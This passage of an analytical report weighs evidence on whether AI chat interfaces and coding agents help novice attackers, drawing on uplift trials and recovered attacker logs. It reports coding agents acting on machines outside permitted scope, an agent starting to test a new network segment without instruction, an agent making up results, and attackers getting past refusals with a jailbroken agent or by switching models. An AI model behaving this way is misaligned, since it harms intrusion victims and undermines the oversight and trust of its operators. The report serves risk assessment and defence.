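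The totals that journalists tend to quote are a poor guide to how many servers a stranger could use at any one time. Xu and colleagues found 16,059 servers on the last day of their scan. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and the median address appeared on five. Some were short-lived experiments, and a computer whose address changes would count more than once. A scan also picks up any decoys that security researchers have set up to attract attackers. But the scan may have missed some servers, because Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's standard port, and Censys had found over a quarter of its servers on other ports. The daily number grew by 53% over the year, and this trend is probably more informative than the number itself.

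Many of these servers would be little use to a criminal. By January 2026, around two-fifths of the addresses listed SmolLM2, the most common model, which has 135 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2 of 2019. But SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other software, and identified about 5,000 hosts that combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%.

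Owners seldom maintain the servers they install. Xu and colleagues checked servers running versions with five known security flaws, and for each flaw, fewer than 3% of the addresses were running a repaired version by the end of the study. Easy installation seems to have let people set up servers that they don't know how to maintain or have forgotten about.

SentinelLABS argues that attackers could use open servers to produce spam and phishing messages in bulk at the owner's expense, with no user account that could be closed to stop them. The argument is sound, but the scans measured only the opportunity for misuse. Xu and colleagues sent no prompts and did not observe what strangers did with the servers. Using an open server also takes more technical knowledge than opening a chat page, so a person with low computer literacy would benefit mainly if someone more skilled built a front end for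 it.

### Who is in a position to notice

Cloud companies could reduce the number of open servers without reading anyone's conversations. In the study by Xu and colleagues, ten hosting providers accounted for 47% of daily observations. Providers could detect exposed installations and warn their customers, and developers of local-model software could add a login or safer network settings. SentinelLABS says these measures do little on home networks, where no provider has the authority to change the owner's computer. It also could not attribute 16% to 19% of hosts to any type of network.

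When people use a model through another company's front end to its API, information about them is split between the two companies. The front end may know who the customer is, while the model's host sees requests from one business account. If a hundred people use that account and one is planning fraud, the host may have to choose between letting him continue and cutting off the other 99 as well. It can avoid that choice only if the front end passes on a separate identifier for each user and acts on complaints.

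Abuse reports from large providers leave out the routes they can't observe. If stricter account controls cause reported misuse to fall, some of the people responsible may have given up and others may have moved elsewhere, depending partly on their skills. A programmer can replace a closed account with a local model in an afternoon, with somewhat worse results. Someone who can manage only a chat page will probably look for another one, perhaps one that runs an open-weight model, and that page's operator can also monitor his use if it chooses to.

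## Testing novices in controlled trials

Unlike user numbers and abuse reports, a controlled trial can show whether a person who misused a model would have failed without it, because the researchers decide who gets the model. They randomly assign similar people to groups, give every group the same task and compare the results. If one group has a model and the other has only existing tools, the difference in their results is the uplift.

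### What a trial has to hold fixed

For the comparison to work, the groups must differ only in what is being tested. Everyone needs the same time, equipment and internet access, and the people who mark the results should not know which group produced them. Random assignment tends to even out differences that researchers can't easily see, such as patience, if the groups are large enough. Researchers can also register their main measure in advance, which stops them from picking the most striking result afterwards.

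The choice of control group determines what a trial measures. Comparing model users with people who have only the internet measures the overall effect of access to a model. A company that wants to put a new app on an existing model should instead compare the app's users with people who use the same model through the old interface. If the model changes too, it will be hard to tell whether the app or the model caused any difference, as it was with ChatGPT's launch.

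Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial without them measures how much help the model can give, while a trial with them measures how much help the public would get from the product.

### Who counts as a novice

AI developers publish safety frameworks that specify which model abilities would call for stronger protection, and some describe the unskilled people the developers are worried about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July refers to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM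 degrees)".

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming, though OpenAI was still applying the framework in September.

Neither definition describes a complete beginner or mentions computer literacy. A trial of science undergraduates therefore matches the frameworks well, but it provides little evidence about people who would struggle to install a program.

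OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks depend on how much the model can do by itself. *Path to Astra* explains that the Astra model reached the "Critical" level because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A user's skill should matter less when the model needs less guidance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, comes closer to usability by listing "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" among its cyber risks. When OpenAI launched an agent for ordinary ChatGPT users in July 2025, the *ChatGPT agent System Card* named "broader user reach" as a new risk. OpenAI treated that launch as High in biology and chemistry, the level it defines by what a novice could do.

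### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with all known AI tools blocked.

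All participants took a four-hour course in using models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests and replies. Participants got objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The five tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

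The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 model users did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not show whether models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model users' success rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without them.

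The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Cell culture is more informative because most people succeeded at it. The success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant. Model users also succeeded about six days sooner. None of the other tasks showed a significant difference.

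Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Model users also got further through the tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, though it is still possible that there was none, and a very large benefit looks unlikely.

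Usage records help explain why the benefit was small. Model users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Two-fifths of model users never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, model users became less convinced that models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

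Model errors caused some of the failures. In the cloning task, which involved analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers. Participants who used models asked for their materials sooner than the other group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Other failures had more to do with the interface. Written replies are a poor way to teach manual technique or show what healthy cells look like, which is presumably why people preferred videos. Hong and colleagues suggest that guided prompting or augmented reality might help novices more, and warn that their results may not apply to models with user-friendly interfaces or tools that automate laboratory work. The trial also provided a laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain.

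The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on the advisory board. A finding of little uplift suits AI developers, but the researchers had registered their main measure in advance and marked the samples blind, which left little room for bias.

### When the model does better than its user

Novices gained far more from models on biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. It defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another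 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, each did coding tasks under only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Participants with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds.

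On the eighth benchmark, a long virology task, the group without models scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Both groups had been given the key scientific paper, and the researchers suspect this removed the need to search for information. If they are right, much of the uplift on such tasks comes from finding the right source.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible, but the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

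Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On another test, LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Someone who pasted each question into a good model and copied out the answer would probably have beaten the average participant on both tests. Novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. But that result is weak evidence that people improve on what models do alone, because a few participants had found the test's questions posted in full online and the researchers cut that part of the study short.

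The model could often produce the right answer, but the user failed to get it or to trust it. Of the participants with models, 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice may not know enough to check answers well. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

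Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered participants, because 89.6% of those with models gave no indication of difficulty overcoming them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a person can run into a refusal and not mention it.

An interface that passed on the whole question and acted on the answer would remove much of this bottleneck, and a coding agent comes close to this. Such an interface still needs a good description of the problem. Benchmark questions include one, but members of the public have to write their own, and a trial led by the University of Oxford shows how poorly they can do this. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do,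 from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better than these users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the correct next step 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

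A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In participants' final lists, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, only slightly more than in the models' suggestions.

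Llama 3 is an open-weight model, so the trial also gives a rough comparison of open and closed models in conversation. Bean and colleagues found that Llama 3 did slightly better than GPT-4o at naming conditions when the models were tested without users, and that the two models' users got similar results, with overlapping margins of error. The difficulty of holding a useful conversation affected these users' results much more than whether the model's weights were open.

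Two cheaper tests, medical exam questions and conversations with simulated patients, did not predict how well real people would do. A developer who wants to know what novices can do with a product therefore has to test it with real novices.

People who know the subject seem to have less trouble. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Students with a model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. The two medical trials used different cases and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a chat interface helps most when the user knows which details matter and can recognise a good answer. If so, people with some training may gain more from a chatbot than complete beginners.

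### Experienced testers with a coding agent

The evidence on coding agents comes from people who were already skilled at the task. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 penetration testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. One randomly chosen tester in each pair could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other worked without any language model. Each tester had eight hours to find weaknesses in an identical practice network. They could reach its outer part directly but had to break through to the internal machines.

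| | With the coding agent | Without a model | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average number of machines with a finding | 5.70 | 2.55 | Not reported |
| Testers with findings on internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | None |
| Testers who acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 | 73 |

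The tester with the agent had more findings and a higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. Experts rejected about a quarter of the findings these testers submitted, mostly because the evidence did not support them or they repeated another finding. The table counts only accepted findings. The extra cost was roughly 5% of each tester's fee of 1,000 yuan (about $150). The best individual score, however, came from a tester without a model.

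The out-of-scope actions were attempts on machines that the testers had no permission to touch. Four people accounted for 87% of these actions in the agent group, but the problem was widespread even without them. In one case the agent found a new part of the network and began testing it without being told to. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but these results suggest that even experienced people don't fully control which machines an agent targets, so an unskilled user could easily do more damage than he intended.

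Working alone, the agent found many weaknesses in the outer network but never gained a foothold on an internal machine. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper attacks still need a person. The testers stepped in 1,131 times, about once every eight and a half minutes per tester, and in nearly half of these interventions they told the agent what to do next. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one tester asked it to look more widely and reached the internal network, while another accepted a similar report and stopped.

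A novice who states a goal and waits would probably get results closer to those of the agent alone, because he wouldn't know when to overrule it. But the comparison relies on a single run of the agent alone. Even if the agent could succeed by itself 65% of the time, as testers who used it did, a single run would fail about a third of the time. Several dozen runs would give a much better idea of what it can do unaided. A stronger model might not need human help.

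The participants were not novices. Of the 20 in each group, 13 had either extensive professional experience or a sustained record of independent testing, and only one was at the lowest experience level, which still required practical project work. The control group also had neither the model nor the harness, so the trial does not show how much testers would have gained from using the same model in a plain chat window.

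Practitioners seem to think the harness is worth having. Yu and colleagues also surveyed people with penetration-testing experience, almost all in China. Of the 159 who used models for this work, 54% relied mainly on general coding agents and only 9% on chat interfaces.

### A trial that would isolate the interface

None of these five trials changed the interface while keeping the model the same. Doing so would take four groups. A to D stand for the share of people in each group who complete the task.

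| | Plain chat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight model | A | B |
| Open-weight model | C | D |

The average effect of the interface is ((B − A) + (D − C)) / 2. The average effect of using an open model is ((C − A) + (D − B)) / 2. The interaction, (D − C) − (B − A), measures how much more an agent adds to an open model than to a closed one. With a fifth group that has only the internet, researchers could also measure uplift over existing means.

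The two models should get similar scores on relevant tests when they run alone, or a difference in ability will look like an effect of openness. The model versions should also stay the same throughout the trial. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both let participants use new models that came out partway through their trials.

Researchers comparing open and closed models would learn more about misuse if they offered each model as people normally use it, with the closed model on its developer's service and the open model on an independent host. The comparison would then include the effect of the host's safeguards, which is a large part of the debate over open weights. If they instead hosted both models themselves with no safeguards, participants might not notice any difference, and the researchers would learn little about misuse.

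The task should take place entirely on a computer, where interfaces ought to matter most. A practice network like the one Yu and colleagues used would work, as long as it had no outside connection and the test environment blocked out-of-scope actions. Participants should have no security training, and half should have low computer literacy, as measured by a short practical test. They should install and set up the software themselves. Hong and colleagues taught everyone to use models and supplied computers that were already set up. That was sensible for their question, but here it would remove part of the difference the trial is meant to measure.

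The main outcome would be whether a person completes the task within eight hours. The researchers should also record the furthest stage each person reaches, the time taken, any refusals by the model and any attempts to leave the permitted network. Running each combination of model and interface many times without a participant would show how much the participant improves or worsens the result. In the plain chat, the model can't act on the network itself, so the researchers would give it a full written description and score its plan.

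The number of people needed depends mostly on how often they succeed. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual approximation is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with the chat and the agent, and n is the number of people using each interface. Both models count towards the comparison, so each of the four groups needs only half of n.

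| Success with chat | Success with agent | People per group | Total in four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 40 | 160 |
| 20% | 30% | 146 | 584 |
| 5% | 10% | 216 | 864 |

The last row shows what would happen if the task were as hard as the laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Researchers should therefore run a pilot study first to find a task that about a fifth of chat users can complete. Scoring the stages people reach would also help, because someone who completes most of the task would then count for more than someone who never starts.

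If the effect is as large as in the first row, 160 people would be enough to detect it. Adding 80 people with only the internet would make it possible to detect a rise from 5% without a model to 20% with a chat interface. At the rate Yu and colleagues paid, fees for all 240 participants would total about $36,000. An AI company or a government institute could afford a trial of this size.

The trial would be too small to measure the interaction reliably. Detecting a 20-point difference between the agent's effect on the open model and its effect on the closed one would take about 630 people in the four main groups. It would take the same number to find out whether an agent helps people with low computer literacy more than it helps everyone else. If it does, the agent is mainly removing the difficulty of operating software. If it helps both groups equally, it is probably also supplying knowledge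 of the task, and restricting easy interfaces would do less to hold back people who are already good with computers.

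## Checking the trials against real intrusions by unskilled attackers

Records of real intrusions are a useful check on the trials because the attackers choose their own targets and tools and keep going for weeks without a researcher watching. Real intrusions have no control group, though, so researchers can't use them to measure uplift as they can with a trial. In 2026 investigators recovered long logs of what low-skilled attackers asked coding agents to do and what the agents did.

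### What to look for in an incident

An assessor should first work out what the attacker already knew. Requests for help with simple things are good evidence of low skill, because someone who asks how to run a program he has been given probably couldn't have written it. Plain-language orders are weaker evidence. Trend Micro describes an operator who managed a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, entirely through Russian-language requests to an AI. He may not have known the commands for the control software, or he may have found it quicker to ask the AI.

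The assessor then has to separate the attacker's contribution from the tool's. This is easier with coding agents than with chat pages, because the agents' logs record each request next to the actions that followed. If the attacker named only a target, and the agent found the weakness and wrote the attack code, the agent supplied most of the task knowledge. If the attacker told the agent which weakness to use and how, the agent mainly saved time.

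Successes need confirmation beyond the agent's account, since agents sometimes report results they did not achieve. Failures deserve as much attention, because they show which obstacles the tool did not remove.

It is harder to decide whether older tools would have been enough for an intrusion. Long before language models, attackers could download scanners and ready-made exploits (programs that take advantage of known flaws). An AI agent that uses only known flaws adds little risk if the attacker could have operated the older tools himself. If he couldn't, the agent made the intrusion possible, even though it used no new techniques.

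The answers may also change partway through an attack. The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024), an early attempt to work out whether generative AI helps hackers, split the question by phase of attack and type of attacker. This still makes sense, because a person may get into a network easily and then not know what to do with the data.

### A stolen coding agent

The first case became known when a server's owner discovered an intruder and copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, reports that the directory contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, mostly with Claude Code and some with Codex, and records of breaches at 14 or more companies.

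The attacker often gave a vague instruction and let Claude decide how to carry it out. Claude researched exposed services, identified likely weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it had access and collected the data. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that he "did not need to be an expert operator".

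He was familiar with servers, though. He copied Claude Code from a software developer's hacked machine instead of installing it in the usual way, and his files contained other stolen installations. The developer's machine was under attack by 2 February, and two weeks later the attacker moved the whole installation to his own server. Claude helped with hacking the developer's machine too, so it is hard to tell how much he could have done alone. The theft also helped disguise his activity, because the installation's history contained months of harmless web design.

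Refusals hardly slowed him down. OALABS Research counted ten policy blocks in over 1,000 sessions, and he got past most of them. According to Help Net Security, most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He eventually received a list of options and an estimate of what each company's data was worth.

Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money from the data or from his attempts to steal Bitcoin. A price estimate is little use to someone with no buyer and no experience of extortion. He was also careless with his identity. He asked Claude to help edit a CV containing his full name and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to it while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines.

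So the agent got him into companies' systems but helped much less with the later phases, when he needed contacts and some caution. This fits the earlier prediction that interfaces would add little to a person's practical means. But this is only one person, and the logs may not cover everything he did after the break-ins.

Much of the work involved flaws that were already public. Where someone had published a ready-made exploit, a patient novice might have got it to work with older tools. Where there was only a description of the flaw, the attacker would have had to write the exploit himself, but Claude wrote it for him. The models he used were at least a generation old by the time of the report, and its editor thinks that less restrictive models, such as the Chinese model Kimi, could probably have done the same work. He may well be right, but we can't tell from the logs, because the attacker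 used only Claude and Codex.

### Six weeks of plain-language orders

A second attacker left his server's home directory open to the internet. SOCRadar, a company that sells threat intelligence, found it in November 2026 and named him BabidiGhost. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises the company's first report, which covered nine days. The attacker gave 1,801 orders in plain French to an agent called Hermes, and sometimes couldn't find the files it had produced for him. The agent wrote the scanners, the exploits and the programs that stole the data.

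The hacker seems to have had only a vague idea of how the agent worked. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one order he asked for stolen bank records in neatly arranged files, and in another he asked whether the agent had any cryptocurrency keys in its memory.

He still gave 1,801 orders, or about 200 a day. Even if he worked 16 hours a day, that is one roughly every five minutes, more often than the professional testers in the coding-agent trial intervened. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of his orders were surely trivial, but he clearly didn't just state a goal and leave the tool to do the rest. A tool that removes the need for technical skill can still require a great deal of persistence.

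SOCRadar studied 14 of the attacker's targets closely. He breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four, and did only reconnaissance on the other five. An insurer lost its customer database through a dashboard that nobody had patched since 2023. He took about 8.6 gigabytes of Belgian town hall files from a storage system with a weak administrator password.

Ordinary defences stopped him elsewhere. Eleven password-guessing programs failed against accounts that also required a temporary code. He found 49 bank addresses, but all accepted connections only from approved locations. A cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts.

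A week later, SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) showed that the operation was far larger. The company learned from a second server that he had taken over 1,093 installations of Metabase, the same kind of dashboard that had exposed the insurer. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) gives further details from that report, which covers 16 October to 25 November. He succeeded with about one in 18 of the 19,979 installations he targeted. The agent's recorded bill for using the model was about $27, or two and a half cents for each one he took over.

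This suggests a limit to what we can learn from the trials. In the penetration-testing trial, everyone faced the same network, and the agent working alone never got inside it. BabidiGhost could abandon a difficult target and try another. A professional who breaks into half of 20 carefully chosen targets has ten victims, but a novice whose agent succeeds against 5.5% of 20,000 targets has about 1,100. When attempts cost almost nothing, a low success rate does little to protect the public as a whole, although it still protects people who have secured their systems.

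He also got further into some networks than the trial would suggest. He gained control of the system that manages all user accounts at a French local government body, and took over the videoconferencing equipment of a United Nations office in Kenya. The organisations he got into were presumably the weaker ones, but a real attacker only needs to find weak targets.

#### Known flaws and a prepared agent

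SOCRadar found no use of previously unknown flaws in the operation. Metasploit, a free toolkit much older than ChatGPT, had a ready-made exploit for the 2023 dashboard flaw, and dozens of copies of the exploit were available elsewhere. A competent attacker could therefore have carried out at least some of these intrusions without AI.

The answer is probably different for BabidiGhost. Someone who loses track of his own output would struggle to set up a scanner, match each result to the right exploit, repair what broke and sort the stolen records. The agent linked these tasks together, which seems to account for most of the added risk in this case, though nobody can check what he would have managed without it.

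Still, "unskilled" may be too strong. SOCRadar called him low-skilled in its first report and "low-to-moderate" in its second. He ran at least 15 virtual servers and had taken control of another company's machine to host the agent. He also relied on a more skilled French-speaking group, which had already built the altered version of Hermes. That model refused only 41 of 5,779 requests.

The model was a version of DeepSeek's Flash, which he used through a hosted service. The service's provider revoked his key on 14 November, and the agent stopped. The attacker's last order on the second server came 11 days later, although Faisal and others took the revocation to be the end of the operation. The provider could cut him off from its own service but not from the model, since other companies can host the same weights.

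The attacker in the OALABS case used closed-weight models and BabidiGhost used an open-weight one, yet both got into organisations they would probably have struggled to breach alone. Both had an agent that could act on error messages and try again. Two cases are too few to show how much that mattered compared with the choice of model, but they don't support the idea that only open-weight models let unskilled people carry out such intrusions.

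### Selling ransomware without being able to write it

People had begun to depend on models for technical crime before these intrusions. Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes someone who depended on Claude to write the ransomware they sold. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company says that people with few technical skills have used AI to do work that once took years of training, including developing ransomware.

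The buyers gained less than the seller did, because criminals had been renting out ransomware for years and unskilled customers could already get it. The change was that someone without the skill to build ransomware could now become a supplier. That adds competition and perhaps lowers prices, but ransomware on sale is weaker evidence of harm than a breached company, because the buyer still has to get it into somebody's network.

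The criminal in another case from the same report seems to have been skilled already, though the case is easy to mistake for a novice's work. He gave Claude Code a detailed written guide to his preferred methods. The agent let him do the work of a team, stealing data from what may have been 17 or more organisations. He threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

Anthropic's account of North Korean workers who got remote technology jobs under false pretences is more relevant to usability. The workers appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude, yet some kept their jobs. Keeping a job is a more demanding test than a single lucky break-in, because an employer sees the worker's output repeatedly. But the workers had the support of a state-run scheme, which an ordinary novice lacks.

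Anthropic based these accounts on its own logs of the conversations and the agent's actions, which outsiders can't examine. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed a later Anthropic disclosure, about a Chinese spying campaign, because it contained no technical details that others could use to check it. Check Point contrasts this with a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, for which investigators recovered the attacker's servers. One operator had given 1,088 prompts, and the AI had run 5,317 commands. This is much better evidence of what happened, but these figures don't show how much the operator could have done without the AI.

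### Skill in the logs that Cisco recovered

In August 2026, Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published *Keep going bro you've got this*, a study of a large collection of logs that attackers had left behind while using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Novices could build working tools, but the tools did little and the novices couldn't improve them. Skilled attackers built systems that went from finding a victim to keeping control of its computers without human help.

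Talos often judged a person's programming separately from their skill at the task they were attempting. This is useful because someone can be good at one and not the other.

| Project | Skill at the task | Programming skill | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding targets with traffic | Low | Low | A basic working tool, followed by constant trouble fixing it |
| Mass email to old addresses | Intermediate to advanced | Novice to intermediate | A system for tens of millions of records, with broken authentication and unreliable counts |
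| Harvesting passwords and keys | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Data from 54 targets; one target list held 9,180 |
| Testing Brazilian websites, perhaps with permission for some | Junior to intermediate | Lower than his security skill | About 1.9 million passwords tried without a successful login |

The people in the middle two rows got the most from the model. They knew what they wanted and could tell when something was wrong, but couldn't have written the software themselves. The mass emailer noticed impossible delivery figures and had the model find the cause, which was often one of its own earlier changes. The man with the traffic-flooding tool had little idea how it worked. The model delivered a basic version but later began to object, and he then had to keep arguing with it to get anything repaired.

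This agrees with the trial in which medical students did well with a chatbot. A model can do a person's programming more easily than it can tell them whether the result makes sense. It also means that the people to worry about include experienced fraudsters and spammers who were never good with software, as well as beginners at crime.

Talos's conclusion needs some care because skilled attackers also achieve more than unskilled ones without AI. The gap between the two groups when both use AI therefore doesn't measure the difference in uplift. If an expert could already build a good attack system in a month and now needs a week, AI has saved three weeks. A novice who could build nothing before and now has a clumsy tool may have gained more. The logs cover only attackers who used a model, so they don't show which group benefits more.

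The skill ratings may also be slightly circular. Talos inferred people's skill from the same logs that recorded their results, and a bad result makes the person behind it look like a beginner. Independent evidence, such as a work history or messages from before the person used AI, would make the ratings more reliable.

One of the cases that looks more profitable may not belong in the tally. A Turkish-speaking operator got into other people's computers by trying blank and default passwords, then used them to mine cryptocurrency. At the peak, 582 computers were connected, and he received payments. He used AI heavily on the same servers, but none of the recovered conversations connects it directly to the mining tools. Counting every criminal who had a coding agent on his machine would include some crimes that didn't need one.

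Refusals often failed to stop attackers across models and platforms. When one model kept refusing an attacker's requests, the attacker switched to a model without such limits and finished the job there. Some refusals did hold, including several against people looking for flaws in companies' systems to report for a reward. These people often contributed little beyond demands for better results. When they do find something to submit, it is likely to be poor, and the company still has to spend time reading it.

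### The attackers who leave no logs

We have these records because the attackers were careless. The attacker in the OALABS case kept his logs on somebody else's server, BabidiGhost published his by accident, and Talos says it could do its research because "actors make mistakes". The records therefore leave out careful attackers, who are probably more skilled on average. This means we can't conclude that most criminals who use coding agents are novices. We also can't conclude that novices always expose themselves, because some with better habits might still be at work.

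The filter affects tools as well as people. Coding agents leave session files on the computer where they run, while the history of a chat page mostly stays with the company that runs it. Recovered files will therefore include many coding agent sessions, no matter how popular chat pages are with criminals. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study used mostly closed models. This is true of the logs, but they came from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people generally use with closed models, so they are weak evidence of how many other attackers run open weights in private.

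Security companies also have something to sell. SOCRadar sells monitoring services, and a story about one hapless man and a thousand servers helps sell them. Talos advises organisations to start exploring AI agents for their security teams, and its parent company sells security products. The editor of OALABS, who reverse-engineers software for a living, has a different interest. He says that false alarms from AI safeguards have obstructed his work, and he argues against making models refuse more. These interests are a reason to rely on the counts more than on the adjectives, and to ask who confirmed the counts, though they don't make the logs false.

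SOCRadar's figures are only partly confirmed. It found that BabidiGhost's agent had made up results at least once, and it counted only results with supporting evidence. It notified the organisations but rightly did not enter their systems to check, so its figures come largely from the attacker's files. I would want at least a few victims to confirm the contents of those files before treating 1,093 as exact.

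The biggest gap in incident reports is that they leave out people who tried and gave up. Suppose that 20 novices use coding agents to break into companies in a year. Their success rate would be 50% if 40 novices tried and 0.1% if 20,000 did, but the incident reports would look the same. The reports can show that something is possible and roughly how much damage one person can do, but not how likely the next novice is to succeed. Even a very low success rate would matter if each success compromised another thousand servers.

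AI companies can best fill this gap for hosted models. They could sample accounts used to attempt intrusions, estimate each user's skill from the early requests, and report how far each user got before succeeding, stopping or losing access. Assessors reviewing a new coding agent should ask for these figures.

Underground forums are another source of evidence, because people complain there when something doesn't work. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects posts from these forums and shares them with researchers. A useful study would follow beginners who ask for help with AI tools, see how many later describe a working attack, and compare them with beginners who asked about older hacking kits. Forum posts have their own biases, because sellers exaggerate, members boast, and people who give up may stop posting. Researchers who watch public forums also miss private groups, as OpenAI's team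 did with GPT-2.

### How much a lay attacker still has to learn

*Beyond Release* claimed in early 2025 that lay attackers would need to learn more before they could carry out sophisticated attacks. That claim no longer holds in practice for one task, breaking into an organisation that has left a known flaw or a weak password exposed to the internet. Two people with limited skill did this repeatedly, and neither seems to have learned much about programming in the process.

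These attacks used known flaws, so one could still call them unsophisticated, but an insurer's customers lose their bank details just the same.

The claim holds up better against well-defended targets. BabidiGhost failed to get into the banks that accepted connections only from approved locations, despite his agent's persistence. A stronger model might find another way in, so this part of the claim could soon be out of date. On present evidence, the claim also holds up for making money. The attacker in the OALABS case has no confirmed earnings. BabidiGhost emailed 7,647 fake tax fines and captured at least seven payment cards, which is harmful but a modest return on six weeks' work, unless he also sold the stolen data.

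Neither man was a complete beginner with computers. Both could operate servers and keep an agent running, which many people who use a chat page every day couldn't do. The cases are therefore weak evidence about people who can't install software. For them, the remaining obstacle is mostly setting up and running the agent, and a simpler installer or a ready-made hosted version could remove it without any improvement in the model.

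## Assessing tools that put one interface over many models

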